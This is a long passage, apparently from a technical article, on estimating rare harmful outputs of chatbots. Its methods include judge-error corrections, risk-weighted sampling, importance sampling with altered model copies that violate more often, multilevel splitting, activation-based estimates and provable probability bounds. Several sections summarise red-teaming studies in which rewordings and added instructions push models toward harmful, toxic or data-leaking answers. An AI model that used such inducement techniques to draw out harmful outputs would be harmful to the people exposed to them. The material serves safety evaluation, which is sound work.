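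An evaluator can catch this kind of fault by running known violations through the whole system and checking whether the reported count rises. The same test also estimates the judge's sensitivity, which lets a count of zero bound the true violation rate. If the pharmacy's judge flags none of 10,000 answers, the rule of three puts *s* × *r* below 0.03%. If the judge catches at least 20% of violations, the true rate is below 0.15%. The coffee agent's check had caught none of 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, in which case no number of passed conversations would limit the true rate.

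### Human labels have errors too

These methods assume human labels are correct. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The annotators disagreed on eight, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect.

According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people answer "no" more often when positive cases are rare, so they miss more of them. A majority vote may not help much, because annotators who see the same mix of cases tend to make the same mistakes. The Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct human labels, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the correction multiplies the variance by about 1/(*s* − *f*)². If people catch 80% of violations (*s* = 0.8) and raise almost no false alarms (*f* ≈ 0), the variance rises by about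 56%.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating *s* and *f* separately. The judge labels a large set of outputs, and both the judge and people label a small random set. The small set shows how far the judge's rate is off, and the evaluator subtracts the difference:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate on the small set)

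Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags 0.19% of a million answers. In another 10,000 answers that people also check, the judge flags 19 and people find 10 violations, so the judge's rate is too high by 9 in 10,000, or 0.09 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the violation rate is 0.19% − 0.09% = 0.10%. If the human labels are right and both sets come from the same traffic, this estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is.

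A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate. The method uses the value that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.47 for the pharmacy's judge.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used human labels for 10% of the votes and computed 90% intervals for how often one model won. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average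 widths of these intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++.

These results favour PPI++ over Rogan-Gladen, but they don't show that the judge was any use. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and an ordinary interval from those labels alone would be about 0.25 wide. The judges were also weak and the win rates were near 50%, a long way from rare violations. For the pharmacy's example, with a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 human labels and practically unlimited judge labels, the formulas give:

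| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.032 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.037 |
| PPI | 0.033 |
| PPI++ | 0.024 |

Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both do slightly worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does better, but the million or more machine labels help only as much as about 7,400 extra human labels would. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which is 0.43 here. The pharmacy would gain more from cutting the judge's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% than from any choice of formula. The squared correlation would rise to 0.81, and 10,000 human labels combined with the judge's would be as informative as more than 50,000 human labels alone.

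Shen and colleagues propose a method that estimates *r*, *s* and *f* together but keeps *s* and *f* within ranges that the human labels support. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, and a version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. But if the ranges are wrong, the estimate is biased, and when violations are rare, almost all of the bias comes from *f*. At a true rate of 0.1%, an error in *f* shifts the estimate about 1,000 times as much as an equal error in *s*.

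With Rogan-Gladen, an evaluator can measure a judge's *s* and *f* once and reuse them if they are the same for every model, whereas PPI++ generally needs new human labels for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on biology questions, where one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. With shared values of *s* and *f*, Rogan-Gladen estimated that the better model was 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ correctly ranked the better model ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points. Both judges were much worse at grading one model's answers than the other's. The pharmacy should therefore label fresh answers after it updates its chatbot, even if the judge stays the same.

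People can also check every output that the judge flags. In the pharmacy example, that means reading 1,899 answers per million, which would remove nearly all the false alarms and leave 900 confirmed violations. The 100 missed violations are harder to count because they make up only about 1 in 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged answers. People would have to read tens of thousands of unflagged answers to find a few.

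### Sampling risky items more often

The same amount of human checking can give a better estimate if the sample contains more violations. Suppose a program marks 10,000 of the pharmacy's million monthly answers as risky. People then check a random 5,000 of the risky answers and a random 5,000 of the other 990,000. Each risky answer had a 1 in 2 chance of selection and each of the others had a 1 in 198 chance, so a violation counts as 2 in the first group and 198 in the second. If the checkers find 40 violations among the risky answers and one among the rest, the pharmacy estimates 40 × 2 + 198 = 278 violations, or 0.028%. At that rate, a simple random sample of 10,000 answers would contain about three violations instead of 41.

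Pinterest has used this principle every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to posts that break a given rule. Existing safety models give each post a risk score, and the chance of drawing a post is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by that score. A language model then labels the sample. If *V* is a sampled post's number of views, *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the chance of drawing the post, then:

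estimated rate = Σ (*V* × *Y* / *q*) / Σ (*V* / *q*)

Dividing by *q* corrects for sampling risky posts more often, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation with a violation rate of about 0.5%, using the score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. A badly outdated score made the interval 63% wider than a good one did, but the estimates remained correct on average. Relying too heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few posts with tiny selection probabilities dominated the result.

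Reweighting doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. In the pharmacy's sample, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about five of the 5,000 ordinary answers. Each would count as 198 answers, so together they would add about 990 false violations to an estimate of 278. When the measured rate jumps at Pinterest, the system labels the same posts again, and experts check the flagged posts that affect the estimate most before anyone treats the rise as real.

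To measure *s* and *f*, Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and applies the same weights to their labels. If the judge makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, a separate test set that counted every post equally would give the wrong error rates.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. The pharmacy's judge is well above the first threshold, because its *f* of 0.1% is about half the measured rate of 0.19%. For a chatbot with one violation per million answers, *f* would have to be below about one in ten million to leave the rate uncorrected, and no realistic number of human labels could confirm an *f* that low.

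Pinterest keeps its absolute violation rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues report other operating results. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect changes of 5 to 6.5% in the weekly average. Machine labelling cut the cost more than tenfold and the delay about 15-fold. A majority vote of three language models had an F1 score within two points of a single trained reviewer's. Unclear rules and shifts in what people were posting, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, often caused more of the day-to-day swings than sampling error did.

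### From posts to model outputs

The pharmacy could use most of this system on its chatbot's logs. One post may get thousands of views, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, so *V* is 1 and how often an answer is sampled depends only on its risk score. One sample can also give separate rates for different groups, such as questions from kidney patients, if it contains enough items from each group. For agents, the item to sample and label should be the whole conversation, because the worst-detected faults in the coffee study were those a judge could recognise only by comparing several turns.

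A risk score built for known kinds of violation may give a new kind a low score. The estimate would still be correct on average, but most samples would contain no violations of the new kind, and in the occasional sample that included one, it would carry an enormous weight. The pharmacy should therefore draw a good share of the sample from answers with low scores.

Pinterest's precision also depends on counting many violations. By Dobi and colleagues' formulas, detecting a 5% change from one week to the next requires nearly 900 violations in each day's sample, if all carry similar weight. The pharmacy's chatbot, at one violation per million answers, would take about 75 years to produce enough for one day's sample.

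## Can rare violations be estimated with fewer samples?

Suppose one question about the painkiller makes the pharmacy's chatbot state an illegal dose 1 time in 10,000, and the pharmacy wants to estimate that probability to within 10%. If it samples *n* outputs and counts the violations, the standard error, as a fraction of the true probability *p*, is:

relative error = √((1 − *p*) / (*n* × *p*))

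For a relative error of 10%, *n* has to be about a million. Nearly all the precision comes from the 100 or so violations in the sample, and the pharmacy has to generate the other 999,900 outputs to find them. If the probability were one in a million, it would need 100 million outputs. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to make violations more frequent in a test and then correct the estimate for the increase.

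### Importance sampling

Pinterest does this with existing posts by sampling risky ones more often and giving each less weight. Importance sampling applies the same idea to text a model has not yet generated. The tester samples from a second model, an altered copy of the original that violates the limit more often, and gives each output a weight.

Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives to output *y*, and *Q*(*y*) the probability that the second model gives to it. Let *v*(*y*) be 1 if *y* is a violation and 0 if not. Then:

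*p* = Σ *P*(*y*) × *v*(*y*) = Σ *Q*(*y*) × [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)] × *v*(*y*)

The second step only multiplies and divides by *Q*(*y*), but it turns the sum into an average over the second model's outputs. The tester can draw *n* outputs from that model and compute:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*y*) × *v*(*y*), where *w*(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)

The tester finds a weight by running the finished text through both models, dividing the original's probability for each token by the altered copy's, and multiplying the ratios. If the original gives an illegal answer a probability of 0.00001 and the altered copy gives it 0.02, the weight is 0.0005.

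In an idealised case, the second model breaks the limit in 20% of its outputs and every violation has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate then averages 0.2 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴, which is the true violation rate. A sample of 400 outputs contains about 80 violations, with a standard deviation of 8, so the relative error is 10%. The pharmacy would need a million ordinary outputs to get the same precision.

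### When the second model misses a kind of violation

Real weights vary, which can ruin the estimate. Suppose half of the chatbot's 1 in 10,000 risk comes from answers that state an illegal figure outright, and the other half from answers that combine legal-looking tablets and times into an illegal total. The second model still breaks the limit 20% of the time, but it states an illegal figure in 19.9% of its outputs and makes the combination error in only 0.1%. The weights are now about 0.00025 for outright illegal figures and 0.05 for combination errors.

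Getting the relative error down to 10% now takes about 25,000 samples instead of 400. Worse, a tester who takes only 400 has a 67% chance of seeing no combination errors. In that case, all the weights in the sample will be identical, and the tester will report a probability of about 5 in 100,000 with a 10% margin of error. The true value is twice that, but the tester can't tell from the data.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

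variance = (*p*² / *n*) × [(1 − *q*) / *q* + *D* / *q*]

*q* is the share of the second model's outputs that are violations, and *D* is the variance of the violations' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the idealised case *D* is zero and the bracket equals 4. With the neglected combination errors the bracket is about 250, and *D* accounts for all but 4 of that. Making the second model produce violations more often therefore helps only if it produces the different violations in roughly the same proportions as the original. Yang and colleagues also note that testers can't rely on their own samples to measure *D*, because the second model hardly ever produces the outputs that contribute most to it.

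If the second model gives some violations a probability of exactly zero, more samples won't help either, because the estimate will always leave those violations out. The second model must be able to produce every violation the original can, a condition statisticians call shared support. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending the two models' probabilities at each token. Shared support doesn't prevent large weights, though. A half-and-half blend guarantees only that each token keeps at least half its original probability, so over 20 tokens a weight can still reach about a million.

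A tester can catch some of these gaps by collecting violations from elsewhere, such as customer complaints, and computing their weights directly. A weight far above the others would reveal a kind of violation that the second model produces too rarely. This works only for kinds of violation that somebody has already seen.

### Savings of 10 to 20 times

Angell and colleagues presented the best-known application to chatbots at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They first sampled answers to 313 harmful requests repeatedly, as described earlier. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, gave a harmful greedy output for only 0.3% of the requests, but repeated sampling produced at least one harmful answer for 17.9%. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. These runs took nearly 16 million outputs.

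The researchers then used a tenth of the requests to choose an altered copy of each model and took 1,000 samples per request from it. For most requests, the weighted estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary outputs. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. With 500 samples it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary outputs would contain no violation 95% of the time.

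That is a useful saving, though far smaller than the 2,500-fold saving in the idealised case. It is also hard to tell how accurate the smallest estimates are. A request with a true violation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no violations in the 10,000-output reference run, and Angell and colleagues excluded such requests from the comparison. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would usually be excluded, and if it stayed in, its reference value would be at least ten times too high. The method's estimates go as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, but the reference runs were too small to check anything far below 10⁻⁴.

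The method also worked on harmless questions. The researchers gave two models 20 leading questions designed to invite flattery and another 20 designed to invite made-up facts, such as a question about the mating habits of a nonexistent octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped most with flattery, the rarer of the two.

Needing fewer samples for each estimate also made the rewording experiment described earlier practical, with 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. The researchers checked some of the results with ordinary sampling, which matters because picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate the effect of wording. They took 100 outputs for each of 100 requests and another 100 outputs for the riskiest rewrite of each request.

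| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | With the riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero for the original wording and 14% for a rewrite. An estimate of zero means only that the altered copy didn't produce a violation that counted, so the pharmacy should test other wordings before relying on that estimate.

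### What the estimates leave out

Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs, so false alarms inflate the result as they do in plain sampling. In a small sample, even one can badly distort the estimate. In the idealised case, acceptable answers make up 80% of the second model's outputs and have an average weight of 1.25. One false alarm among 400 samples therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, roughly 30 times the true probability. People would need to check at least the flagged outputs with large weights.

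Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a source of error and that a capable enough model could misbehave in ways the judge doesn't detect. Their method requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a customer who only sends prompts to a company's server can't use it. They tested only single questions, on small models that answer without reasoning first.

The proposed extension of the method to reasoning models and conversations could take a lot of computation. The weight of an output is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the two models build up. If the two probabilities differ by 5% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens and by more than 10²¹ over 1,000. Conversations also require a simulated user whose replies resemble those of real users.

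The estimates are also prompt-level probabilities, so the pharmacy would still need many prompts from its traffic to find its violation rate, however precisely it measured each one. (Using such estimates to forecast the risk of unseen prompts is a separate problem.)

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. They built more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their altered copies were on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computing time needed to make them. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs, averaged over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. That would be precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk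 from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to tell whether a chatbot is just inside its violation budget or ten times over it.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting needs no second model. It treats a rare event as a series of less rare ones. If an output has to pass through six stages to become a violation, and one in ten outputs at each stage reaches the next, then:

*p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

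The tester needs a score for how close an output is to a violation. Suppose the pharmacy starts with 1,000 partly written answers. It keeps the 100 closest to an illegal dose, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and lets the chatbot continue each copy separately. After six rounds, it multiplies the six observed fractions to estimate the violation rate. If the rounds are independent, 6,000 partial answers give a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million complete answers to achieve the same error.

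In practice the copies share their beginnings, so they aren't independent. The score can also be misleading. If most illegal doses appear in answers that look harmless until the last sentence, the first round will discard nearly all of those answers.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps some of the harmless-looking answers. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look risky. The method replaces them with 50 copies drawn from the risky pair and 50 drawn from the other 98. The first 50 share a weight of 0.02 and the rest share 0.98, so each risky copy has a weight of 0.0004. If three risky copies end in a violation and no other copy does, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.0012.

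All the text comes from the original model and the total weight never changes, so bad sorting makes the estimate less precise but leaves it correct on average. Judges are poor at rating the first few words of an answer, so Liu and colleagues sort by the model's internal activations early on and switch to the judge's score later.

They compared the methods on a tiny model that writes children's stories, measuring how often one opening led to a toxic story. The reference value was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, from about a million stories. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The first row below is a calculation, and the other rows are their results.

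| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Altered copy (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.7 |
| Splitting, sorted by the judge's score alone | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Splitting, sorted by activations and then score | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| Splitting, sorted at random | 2.14 | 7.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method beats the altered copy because its average is closer to the reference. But 40 runs can't really establish that when results vary so much between runs, and the reference itself rests on only 13 toxic stories. Judging by the spread, which is more informative, the best version of splitting needed about half as many samples as plain sampling on this prompt, while the altered copy would have needed about 1.6 times as many. Their method's averages were also closer than the altered copy's when they tested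 Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, but the violation probabilities there were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can handle.

Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of a violation changes. In another test, the researchers first counted only the most toxic stories, then reused the same samples with a lower threshold, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The altered copy's estimate was 3% off under the old definition. Under the new one it was 58% too low, because the copy specialised in the most toxic stories. The estimate from splitting with activations was within about 2% of the new true probability. If the pharmacy later decides that an illegal single dose is also a violation, it could reuse old samples from splitting but should make a new altered copy.

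### Estimating from internal activations

All these methods must produce violations to count them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a tester could estimate the probability of a violation without observing one. To illustrate why this might be possible, they imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but its probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

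In their experiments, unlike the others, the randomness came only from the prompts. The model always picked its top token, so a given prompt always led to the same output. The prompts were random strings of tokens of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code or English words. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a particular token, so the result is a violation rate over a defined set of prompts. The researchers used models with one, two and four layers and found the true rates, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

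Just before a model scores the possible tokens, it represents the whole prompt as a list of numbers called activations. Wu and Hilton collect these lists for *n* random prompts and split each into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. They then combine every first part with every second part to make *n*² lists, which is over 4 billion for 65,000 prompts. To estimate how often the target token ranks first, they use the share of these lists that give it the highest score. Sorting lets them compute this share without checking every pair.

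This works only if the two parts are independent. The researchers choose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose both parts are usually zero, but for one prompt in 1,000 both are large, each with an even chance of being positive or negative. They are uncorrelated if a positive first part goes with a negative second part as often as with a positive one. If a violation requires both to be large and positive, the true rate is 1 in 4,000. Recombining the parts as if they were independent multiplies their separate rates of 1 in 2,000 and gives 1 in 4 million. If the two parts are instead large on different prompts, the true rate is zero, but recombination still gives a positive estimate.

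When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved for a while and then levelled off, still below that of importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption, because more samples would have corrected the other main source of error. Importance sampling, which in their setting searches for prompts that trigger the token, was the most accurate approach overall. They remain interested in using activations partly because a developer could train a model to lower the estimated rate without first finding prompts that cause violations.

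Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to a model's activations. They fit a probability distribution to activations from ordinary prompts and start with 2,000 points. They score each point by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. In each round, they keep roughly the highest-scoring 40% of the points, copy them, and shift the copies at random in a way that keeps them consistent with the fitted distribution. Estimating a rate of one in a million takes about 15 rounds.

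The method doesn't need to combine parts from different prompts, but its estimates depend on the fitted distribution, especially on how much probability it gives to extreme values. For prompts made of hexadecimal characters, a normal distribution led to estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the target tokens tested, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution that the researchers adopted. The choice made little difference for two other kinds of prompt. Some of the points may also not correspond to any possible prompt. Each estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as with recombination.

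### How to score an estimate of a tiny rate

The usual ways of scoring errors work badly for comparing methods that estimate rare violation rates. If the true rate is one in a million and a method returns zero, the squared error is only 10⁻¹², so the method looks very accurate.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate *p* to the estimate *p̂*:

loss = *p*/*p̂* − ln(*p*/*p̂*) − 1

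An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no prompt that produces the rare output. The researchers avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Someone evaluating a real chatbot couldn't do that, because the true rate is what they are trying to estimate.

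Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite:

loss = ∫ from *p* to *p̂* of (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*

The small constant *ε* keeps the denominator above zero, so an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty. The exponent *α* sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high. Above 1.5, the underestimate is penalized more. With *α* at 2 and *ε* at zero, the formula is the Itakura-Saito loss. When losses are averaged over many events, each is also multiplied by a power of *p*, so that the same relative error counts about equally at every rate.

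The best method depended on *α*. The table gives average losses over the eight kinds of prompt, and lower is better. Losses are comparable only at the same *α*.

| Model | Recombination, *α* = 1.5 | Splitting, *α* = 1.5 | Recombination, *α* = 2 | Splitting, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

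Splitting in activation space was usually closer to the true value but sometimes far too low. Recombination tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which is an advantage under a score that penalizes underestimates. Importance sampling, which performed best in Wu and Hilton, did far worse than both on average because its estimates of zero were now scored without adjustment. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the recombination code that had worsened its results.

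The estimates of the true rates are uncertain as well. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs contain only about four cases, so the reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%. When the researchers removed the tokens with the noisiest reference values, splitting no longer clearly beat recombination at *α* = 1.5 in every model, but it kept its advantage for the rarer tokens.

For the pharmacy, an overestimate might delay a safe chatbot by a few weeks, while an underestimate could expose customers to an unsafe one. The pharmacy should therefore prefer a score with a high *α*. Parulekar and Liu suggest an *α* of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. But a method that overestimates on average can still underestimate the rate for the pharmacy's chatbot, so its estimate isn't an upper confidence bound.

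### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | What varies | Smallest rate tested | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs only | Either | About 10⁻⁹, with 4.3 billion runs | Random, and easy to calculate |
| Altered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Outputs for one prompt | About 10⁻⁴ | Too low if the copy neglects a kind of violation |
| Altered copy (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | Outputs for one prompt | 10⁻⁹ | The same |
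| Splitting of partial answers (Liu and colleagues) | Activations and a judge's score | Outputs for one prompt | About 10⁻⁵ | Correct on average, but varies widely between runs |
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | Activations and the final layer | Prompts | 10⁻⁹ | Usually too high, from assuming independence |
| Splitting of activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations and the final layer | Prompts | 10⁻⁹ | Sometimes far too low, from the fitted distribution |

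The methods that estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ did so on small models and artificial events, mostly the appearance of particular tokens. Nobody has yet shown that they work at such low rates for an event like an illegal dose, which a model can express in many ways. For harmful chatbot answers with probabilities around 1 in 10,000, the evidence supports using perhaps 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the story-writing test suggests that the reduction will be smaller for some prompts.

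If the pharmacy rents its model from a supplier and sees only the outputs, it can only use plain sampling. The supplier could run the other methods on prompts that the pharmacy provides. The supplier should report how many violations it saw, how much their weights varied and whether a modest plain sample gave a similar estimate, because a very low estimate alone could mean either that the model is safe or that the altered copy missed some violations. If the pharmacy needs a limit that doesn't depend on sampling luck, it needs a mathematical proof instead of an estimate.

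## Can a limit on the violation probability be proved?

For a single prompt, a proof may establish a lower bound on the violation probability, meaning the risk is at least this high, or an upper bound, meaning it is at most this high. Only an upper bound supports a claim that the chatbot is safe, because a lower bound of one in a billion also holds for a chatbot that breaks the limit in half its answers.

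### A tree of possible answers

A language model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, and the model itself supplies the branch's probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the complete answer at its end. Suppose a customer asks how much painkiller she can take, the tablets contain 25 mg, and the pharmacy has explored this much of the tree, with tokens grouped into phrases:

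| Complete answer | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "No more than" + "100 mg a day" | 0.90 × 0.999 = 0.8991 | Legal |
| "No more than" + "200 mg a day" | 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | Violation |
| "Two tablets" + "twice a day" | 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.0810 | Legal |
| "Two tablets" + "four times a day" | 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.0090 | Violation |
| Anything with another opening | 0.0100 | Unexplored |

The two known violations add up to 0.0099. Nothing in the rest of the tree can reduce that total, so the violation probability is at least 0.99%. For the upper bound, the pharmacy counts everything unexplored as a violation, which gives 1.99%. If it then finds the harmless answer "Ask your pharmacist" with a probability of 0.006, the upper bound falls to 1.39%. Exploring further can only narrow the interval, so the bounds are valid wherever the pharmacy stops.

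Abandoning a branch once it has clearly broken the rule, and counting every answer in it as a violation, would save work. This is valid only if nothing that comes later can undo the violation. An answer that begins "No more than 200 mg" doesn't qualify, because the next words could be "every two days", which comes to 100 mg a day. One that begins "No more than 200 mg a day" does qualify if the pharmacy forbids stating such a dose even in an answer that later corrects it. Under the rule in the insulin study by Healey and colleagues, the search has to check finished answers only, because the missing warning may come in the last sentence.

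This shortcut doesn't work for safe answers, because a harmless beginning can still lead to a violation. To prove that the violation probability is below one in a million, the pharmacy would have to find complete, harmless answers whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely 200-token answer has a probability of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the pharmacy would need more than a billion such answers.

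### Proving that a model is at least this risky

Nazeri and colleagues compute only a lower bound. Their program searches the tree for violations, adds up their probabilities, and stops following a branch as soon as the judge labels it harmful. They tested it on four prompts, of which two were about explosives, one was about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi and one was about robbing a bank. They ran one prompt on Phi-4 and the other three on Llama-3.2-3B, with answers of up to 128 tokens. For three of the prompts, the judge only looked for any of three listed terms.

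Each prompt had ten combinations of temperature and top-*k*, each with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. All ten took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Plain sampling with the same budget found no violations, so its lower bounds were all zero and its upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28%. The search found violations in 38 of the 40 cases, with lower bounds from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

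The highest of these bounds is useful because it means that if a million people sent that prompt, the model would produce at least one violation on average. A bound of 10⁻³⁴ has no practical value, since the true probability could still be several per cent. Lower bounds also can't rank settings by violation probability. For the bank robbery, the bound was about 75 times as high at a temperature of 0.4 as at 1.0, but this may only mean that the search found a larger share of the violations at 0.4.

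### Bounding the risk from both sides

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute both bounds. At each step, their program runs the model once to explore the most probable unfinished branch. It stops when no unfinished branch is more probable than a chosen tolerance, or when its budget runs out. They prove that no other order reaches the tolerance in fewer runs, because any program would have to explore every unfinished branch whose probability exceeds it.

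They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all now more than a year old. In three tasks, they tried to get the models to reveal real email addresses from the energy company Enron, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, with added instructions meant to induce violations. Answers could be at most 16 tokens long in the email task and 32 in the others. The researchers classed a prompt as risky if they could prove that its violation probability was above 10%, and as safe if they could prove that it was 10% or less. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

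| Task | Tolerance | Average gap between bounds (percentage points) | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 10⁻² | 0.4 | 153 | 147 | 0 | 16 |
| Insecure code | 10⁻² | 39.3 | 100 | 24 | 176 | 219 |
| Insecure code | 10⁻³ | 24.7 | 104 | 53 | 143 | 1,161 |
| Insecure code | 10⁻⁴ | 15.3 | 108 | 93 | 99 | 6,126 |
| Toxic text | 10⁻² | 26.8 | 48 | 134 | 118 | 82 |
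| Toxic text | 10⁻³ | 22.4 | 53 | 144 | 103 | 561 |
| Toxic text | 10⁻⁴ | 17.8 | 54 | 151 | 95 | 4,068 |

The email addresses were easy because the answers were short and the model concentrated its probability on a few of them. Its average violation probability was between 48.3% and 48.7%. For insecure code, each tenfold cut in the tolerance multiplied the work by more than five but narrowed the gap between the bounds by only about 38%. If that trend continued, narrowing the gap to 1 in 10,000 would take about 15 more cuts, each multiplying the work by at least five.

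At a tolerance of 10⁻³, a prompt took about two minutes on average across the five models, with 32 prompts running at once. To limit the work, the program also drops the least likely tokens and counts their probability as unexplored. On the code and toxicity tasks, the dropped tokens made up about 2% of the total probability, so the upper bound would typically be at least about 2%, even for a model that never broke the limit.

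The method is better at proving that a model is risky than that it is safe. On the toxicity task, it proved that Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 of the 300 prompts. A baseline that sampled answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones proved this for 52. In a comparison on 50 of these prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues proved 47 risky with the method and 20 with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search.

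Ordinary sampling may well give a tighter upper bound than the proof. The 4,068 runs per prompt in the table's last row could produce about 127 answers of 32 tokens. If none violated the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 2.3%, while the proof left an average gap of 17.8 percentage points. Unlike the sampling bound, the proof can't be wrong by chance. But both depend on the judge, and the proof applies only to the temperature that the researchers chose.

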